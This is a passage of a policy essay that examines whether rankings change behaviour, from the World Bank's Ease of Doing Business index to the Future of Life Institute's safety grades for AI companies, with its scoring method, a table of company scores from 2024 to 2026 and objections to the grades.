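Oxford Insights offers something like the practical assistance in Kelley's model. Its chief executive writes that the firm has helped many governments work out how AI could serve their priorities, and it invites countries to submit evidence for the next edition of its index. This may help officials understand their scores, but it also gives the firm an interest in good relations with the governments it ranks.

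### The Ease of Doing Business ranking

The World Bank's Ease of Doing Business index, which scored countries on how easy their rules made it to start and run a company, provides the best evidence that a ranking can change policy with little diplomacy behind it. In *The Power of Ranking*, Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019) studied the index using media analysis, data on business regulation, an experiment with US portfolio managers and a case study of India. They found that governments changed their regulations in response to the public rankings, and that some reorganized parts of their bureaucracy to rank higher.

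India spent years on a campaign across several agencies to climb the World Bank's ranking, and also began ranking its own states. India rose from 142nd in the 2015 edition to 63rd in the 2020 edition. Indian politicians cared about the ranking because they believed it affected investors and domestic politics. But the World Bank also lends to governments and advises them on reform, which gave its index influence that Stanford or Oxford Insights would struggle to match.

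India's rise also shows how narrow the reforms could be. The World Bank collected its Indian data only in Delhi and Mumbai, so a change in those two cities could move the whole country's rank.

The index's influence made its data worth manipulating. In August 2020 the World Bank paused publication after reports of irregularities in the 2018 and 2020 editions, and its review found that China should have ranked 85th in 2018 instead of 78th. Outside investigators later reported that the bank's leaders had pressed staff over China's data while the bank was seeking more capital from its member countries. Governments had put pressure on trafficking grades too, but this scandal led the bank to discontinue the index in September 2021.

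### Effort that moves towards the measured target

Even an honest ranking can draw effort away from things it leaves out. The Millennium Development Goals, which the United Nations set for 2015, included universal primary education but no equivalent target for secondary schools. Bisbee, Hollyer, Rosendorff and Vreeland (2019), in *The Millennium Development Goals and Education*, used enrolment data from 114 countries to test whether governments shifted effort from secondary to primary schooling. They found that enrolment shifted in that direction, but less so where governments were more accountable.

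AI indices could cause a similar shift if documents are easier to score than enforcement. Broome and Quirk (2015) argue in *Governing the world at a distance* that benchmarks tend to drift towards whatever researchers can easily count, while the numbers make disputed values look neutral. Levy Yeyati (2025) finds this fault in AI readiness indexes. He says that they reward formal strategies and patents but overlook practical uses of AI, and that this particularly disadvantages Latin America and the Caribbean. In the Oxford figures, Switzerland scores 39 on policy capacity, the same as Libya, although Switzerland ranks 26th overall and Libya 134th.

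Countries also seem to be writing AI strategies faster than they put them into practice. The World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* (2025) observes that some countries have strong strategy documents but weak enforcement. In sub-Saharan Africa, Iida and colleagues count 29 countries that have or are developing AI strategies. Thirteen have committed to monitoring risks, but only four have a detailed method for assessing them. Rankings may have contributed to this pattern, but the African Union has also been promoting AI policy, and governments usually write a strategy before they build the means to carry it out.

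## Safety grades for AI companies and how the companies have responded

Safety ratings of AI companies are closer to Kelley's scorecards than most national AI indices are, because the raters want the companies to change particular practices. The best-known ratings come from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. It has graded leading AI companies four times since December 2024. In its two-page summary of the latest edition, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), FLI describes its aim as "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards".

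### How FLI arrives at a grade

For the Summer 2026 edition, FLI's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June on nine companies, using public documents and a 35-question survey. They sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. A safety framework is an AI company's published policy for identifying and managing severe risks from its models. Existential safety covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Seven outside volunteer experts then gave the companies letter grades, with each expert grading the domains they knew best.

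According to FLI's full report, each reviewer decides how much weight to give the indicators within a domain. FLI averages the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averages the six domain scores to get an overall score. It keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation exactly.

They can get close, though. In 2026 Anthropic received a C+ (worth 2.3) for risk assessment, a B- (2.7) for both current harms and safety frameworks, a D+ (1.3) for existential safety, a B (3.0) for governance and a B+ (3.3) for information sharing:

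(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) / 6 = 2.55

FLI published a score of 2.66, which is higher than the letter grades imply because FLI rounds scores down when it turns them into letters. In the first edition, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), Anthropic scored 2.67 on risk assessment and got a C+, since a B- starts at 2.7. In 2026, Anthropic's domain scores were on average 0.11 points higher than its letters suggest.

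Rounding can also make a tiny change look like a downgrade. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C between December 2025 and July 2026 because its score dropped from 2.31 to 2.28. A few reviewers marking it one step lower in a single domain would have been enough to cause that drop. FLI's 2026 report is also inconsistent about the grade, with a C in the scorecard and a C+ in a later passage.

### SaferAI and AI Lab Watch

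SaferAI, a nonprofit that specializes in risk management, rates only the companies' safety frameworks. It examines how a company identifies risks, sets measurable thresholds for them, reduces them and decides who is responsible. In its 2025 ratings Anthropic came first with 35%, followed by OpenAI (33%), Meta (22%), Google DeepMind (20%) and xAI (18%). SaferAI judged none of them better than weak, and the ratings of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had fallen since October 2024.

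AI Lab Watch had a wider scope but fewer resources. Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, described it as unfunded and "just me". He listed actions companies could take to improve safety and scored each company on them as a percentage. In a July 2025 copy of the scorecard, Stein-Perlman (2025) gave Anthropic 35% for sharing information about risks but only 14% for planning, where Google DeepMind led with 26%. He stopped maintaining the site in September 2025. Companies can outlast a rater like this, but not a report that Congress requires every year.

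The three ratings are not independent. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) used SaferAI's assessment directly in the July 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*. In 2026, FLI used SaferAI's indicators and evidence but left the scoring to its own reviewers. FLI also draws on AI Lab Watch's record of the safety research that companies publish. When all three ratings put Anthropic near the top, their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three separate investigations would be.

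### How companies differ from governments

A company may be sensitive to a bad grade because it depends on investors, regulators, staff who could join a rival and customers who could switch. The trade site eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) treated the grades as relevant to which vendors to trust, but warned that they don't certify how safely a model performs. Legal pressure is growing too. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026 over claims that ChatGPT harms minors. But these are reasons for a company to care about safety in general, and there is no good evidence that customers or investors have left a company because of its grade.

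Exposure is less of a problem. FLI's website lists coverage of the first index in English, Chinese and Korean, and in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, Kulp (2025) wrote in Fortune that companies would not want to show off the December 2025 report card.

Prioritization is probably where companies differ most from governments. An AI company that delays a model for more safety tests may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, whereas a government that outlaws trafficking doesn't fall behind its neighbours. The company's audiences may also disagree, with safety researchers sharing FLI's ideal while investors want faster releases. Companies do sometimes give up money on principle. Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract after refusing to allow unrestricted use of its model, although that dispute had nothing to do with a grade.

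FLI has no equivalent of embassy staff, but it publishes advice for each company on improving its score "with relatively modest effort". Some of this advice is specific, such as telling OpenAI to stop its leaders from overriding its Safety Advisory Group, though FLI gave Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek the same three recommendations, word for word. Government AI institutes and groups such as METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, offer more practical help by testing models before release. This help has little connection to the scorecard, because they don't test models to raise companies' FLI grades.

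### Scores from December 2024 to July 2026

| Company | Dec 2024 | Jul 2025 | Dec 2025 | Jul 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
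| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 |
| *Indicators* | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| *Reviewers* | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

The average score of the six companies that FLI has graded every time rose from 1.25 in December 2024 to 1.57 in July 2025 and 1.74 in December 2025, then fell to 1.63 in July 2026. At first sight this looks like a modest success for the grades, followed by a small setback.

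The largest gain came between the first two editions, when OpenAI's score rose by 0.78 points in seven months. FLI also reworked its indicators and changed part of its panel between those editions, so the published figures don't show how much of the gain came from OpenAI's conduct. The last two editions are easier to compare because FLI kept all 35 indicators and added two, on safety incidents and military use. Meta was the only one of eight companies whose score rose between them.

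Anthropic's overall score hardly changed between December 2025 and July 2026, but its letter grade changed in all six domains. It fell from B to C+ on risk assessment and from A- to B+ on information sharing, and rose in the other four.

### Changes that followed FLI's advice

The best evidence that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) influences companies concerns whistleblowing policies, which set out how staff can report safety concerns without retaliation. In July 2025 OpenAI was the only company that had published its full policy, and FLI advised Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to do the same. By December, Anthropic had promised to publish its policy soon, according to FLI's *AI Safety Index* (2025). By the summer of 2026 it had published the policy. Google DeepMind and Meta had shared some details or published related material.

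Anthropic's new policy meets two of Kelley's three tests for influence because it came after FLI's advice and matched it, but no one at Anthropic is known to have credited FLI. Other explanations are also plausible. California had passed SB 53, an AI safety law that protects whistleblowers, and another nonprofit, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, was working on the same problem. OpenAI had published its policy only after journalists revealed its restrictive non-disparagement terms.

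Companies have also become more willing to answer FLI's survey. In 2024 only xAI and Zhipu AI gave substantial answers. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta pointed to public sources instead, and OpenAI declined to take part. Three companies returned the survey in July 2025 and five in December. FLI then told Meta to complete the next one, and Meta did. Max Tegmark, who chairs FLI, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and that the response "shows that they care" (Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026)). He may be right, but he has the same interest in reporting influence as the US diplomats whose cables Kelley read. Answering a survey is also an easy way for a company to show concern.

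New safety frameworks are weaker evidence that the grades influenced companies. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published one by December 2024, and Meta and xAI had done so a year later. But all five had promised frameworks at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, before FLI issued any grades. FLI links the latest updates to approaching legal deadlines in the US and the EU. Zhipu AI made the same promise but still had no published framework in 2026, even though FLI had reminded it in July 2025.

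xAI responded with promises that it mostly didn't keep. Its answers to the 2024 survey included a plan to "write up whistleblower protections soon" and a note that interviews for a safety team were starting. In 2026 FLI's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, and xAI was not among the companies with a published whistleblowing policy. It did publish a safety framework. Stein-Perlman called it "dreadful" and reported that xAI had not replied to the criticism (Reletter's *AI Lab Watch*). In 2026 xAI also failed to return FLI's survey for the first time. Silence like this comes closer than an angry denial to the indifference that would count against Kelley's theory.

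### The weakened pause pledges

A company gives up far more by promising to stop developing a model than by publishing a whistleblowing policy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows that safety frameworks commonly include commitments to halt development if dangerous capabilities emerge before the right protections are in place. By July 2026, FLI's reviewers had concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped such pledges.

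Anthropic replaced a commitment to pause on its own with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework also lets the company adjust its requirements if rivals behave differently. Both companies have publicly supported the option of a pause, but only if other leading developers stop at the same time under terms everyone can verify. This behaviour fits Kelley's idea of prioritization, since the companies may be worried about their reputations but still unwilling to let a rival get ahead.

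FLI barely penalized the retreat in its grades. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's change had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", yet Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B-. Reviewers credited the company with providing more detail than its rivals, naming an officer responsible for the policy and committing to outside review. These are real improvements, but a company has little reason to keep its most demanding promise if adding detail raises its grade more than abandoning the promise lowers it.

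### Other measures of company behaviour

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford researchers helped create, allows another before-and-after comparison. In October 2023, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues scored ten developers on 100 indicators of how openly they described their models, the data behind them and their effects. The average score was 37. Seven months later, they scored 14 developers on the same indicators, and the average was 58.

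For the second edition, the researchers stopped searching for the information themselves and asked developers to submit reports. Each developer disclosed previously unpublished information on about 17 indicators on average. This is clearer evidence of a rater's influence than anything in FLI's scores, because the developers released the information as part of the scoring. In Kelley's account, embassy requests for data had a similar effect.

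After that gain, Wan, Klyman and colleagues reported that the average score fell to 40 in the 2025 edition. They had revised the indicators and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek, so the fall doesn't show that every developer became more secretive. But it suggests that companies may disclose more for one edition without continuing to do so in the next.

A 2025 study scored 16 companies on the voluntary commitments they had made to the White House in 2023. OpenAI came first with 83%, but the average was just over half. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model. Because the study scored public evidence, a zero could mean that a company had poor security or that it hadn't disclosed good security. The study scored the companies only once, so it can't show whether the scores changed their behavior.

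### Objections to the grades

FLI has strong views about the companies it grades. It launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in February 2026, and Axios noted that several of its reviewers share its concerns about advanced AI. Its grades also take into account whether a company answers FLI's survey and whether it has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until the technology is controllable and has public support. Both criteria have more to do with FLI than with safe engineering, and FLI lists the statement among its own projects. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, reported that the chief executive of Z.ai had signed it.

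These are two of ten indicators in one of six domains. If reviewers weighted all ten equally, the two would account for about a thirtieth of the overall score, too little to explain the gap between Anthropic and Mistral. They could still decide a close case. xAI missed a D- by 0.05 points in 2026, so returning the survey might have spared it a failing grade. On the other hand, FLI gave xAI that grade even though its founder, Elon Musk, was an early FLI supporter, according to The American Bazaar.

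Mistral objects that FLI's approach penalizes companies that let anyone download their models. It told Axios that its customers can build in the safety controls they need and that open models help check the concentration of power. The objection is fair for some indicators, such as protecting safeguards from later retraining, which is very hard once a model is public. But it doesn't explain why Mistral has no published safety framework. The Chinese companies have a better case, and FLI conceded in 2025 that its method was "rather Western-centric". Chinese law already regulates their models, so they have less reason to publish voluntary policies. FLI now gives its reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation, but DeepSeek still failed and the other two Chinese companies each got a D-.

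The most serious objection is that companies control most of the evidence. FLI acknowledges that it can't verify what they report and can't always tell poor disclosure from poor practice. A company could therefore raise its grade by improving only its documents, much as governments can write AI strategies they never carry out. FLI reduces this risk by including benchmark results, lawsuits and press investigations, which is partly why xAI failed on current harms. Testing the models themselves would help further. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes one such test, which found large differences in how leading models behave as autonomous agents, with downloadable models doing worst.

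Model tests don't show how a company monitors its systems internally, and undisclosed evidence can change an assessment of that monitoring. In October 2026 METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. But examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of its risk report led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. FLI has repeatedly ranked Anthropic first, partly for its transparency. If the public evidence makes even Anthropic look better than it is, FLI's reviewers may be overrating other companies too.

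### Whether outside auditors could supply better evidence

On 3 December 2026 the White House said that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. SpaceX now owns the former xAI, which MITSMR Middle East lists by its new name, SpaceXAI. The agreement covers five of the nine companies that FLI grades, including one that had stopped answering FLI's questions. It does not cover Mistral or the three Chinese companies.

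Auditors who could read internal records and question staff might be able to determine things that FLI can't, such as whether a company follows its own safety framework, but much depends on the terms of the audits. The commitment is voluntary, and minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors. The companies would also choose and presumably pay their auditors, and FLI's reviewers already see payment as a limit on the independence of outside safety tests. Illinois has gone further with a law, SB 315, that requires independent audits.

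The audits could add to reputational pressure only if the auditors applied the same standards to every company and published at least their main conclusions. If the auditors report only to the companies and the White House, FLI will still have to grade each company on what it chooses to disclose.
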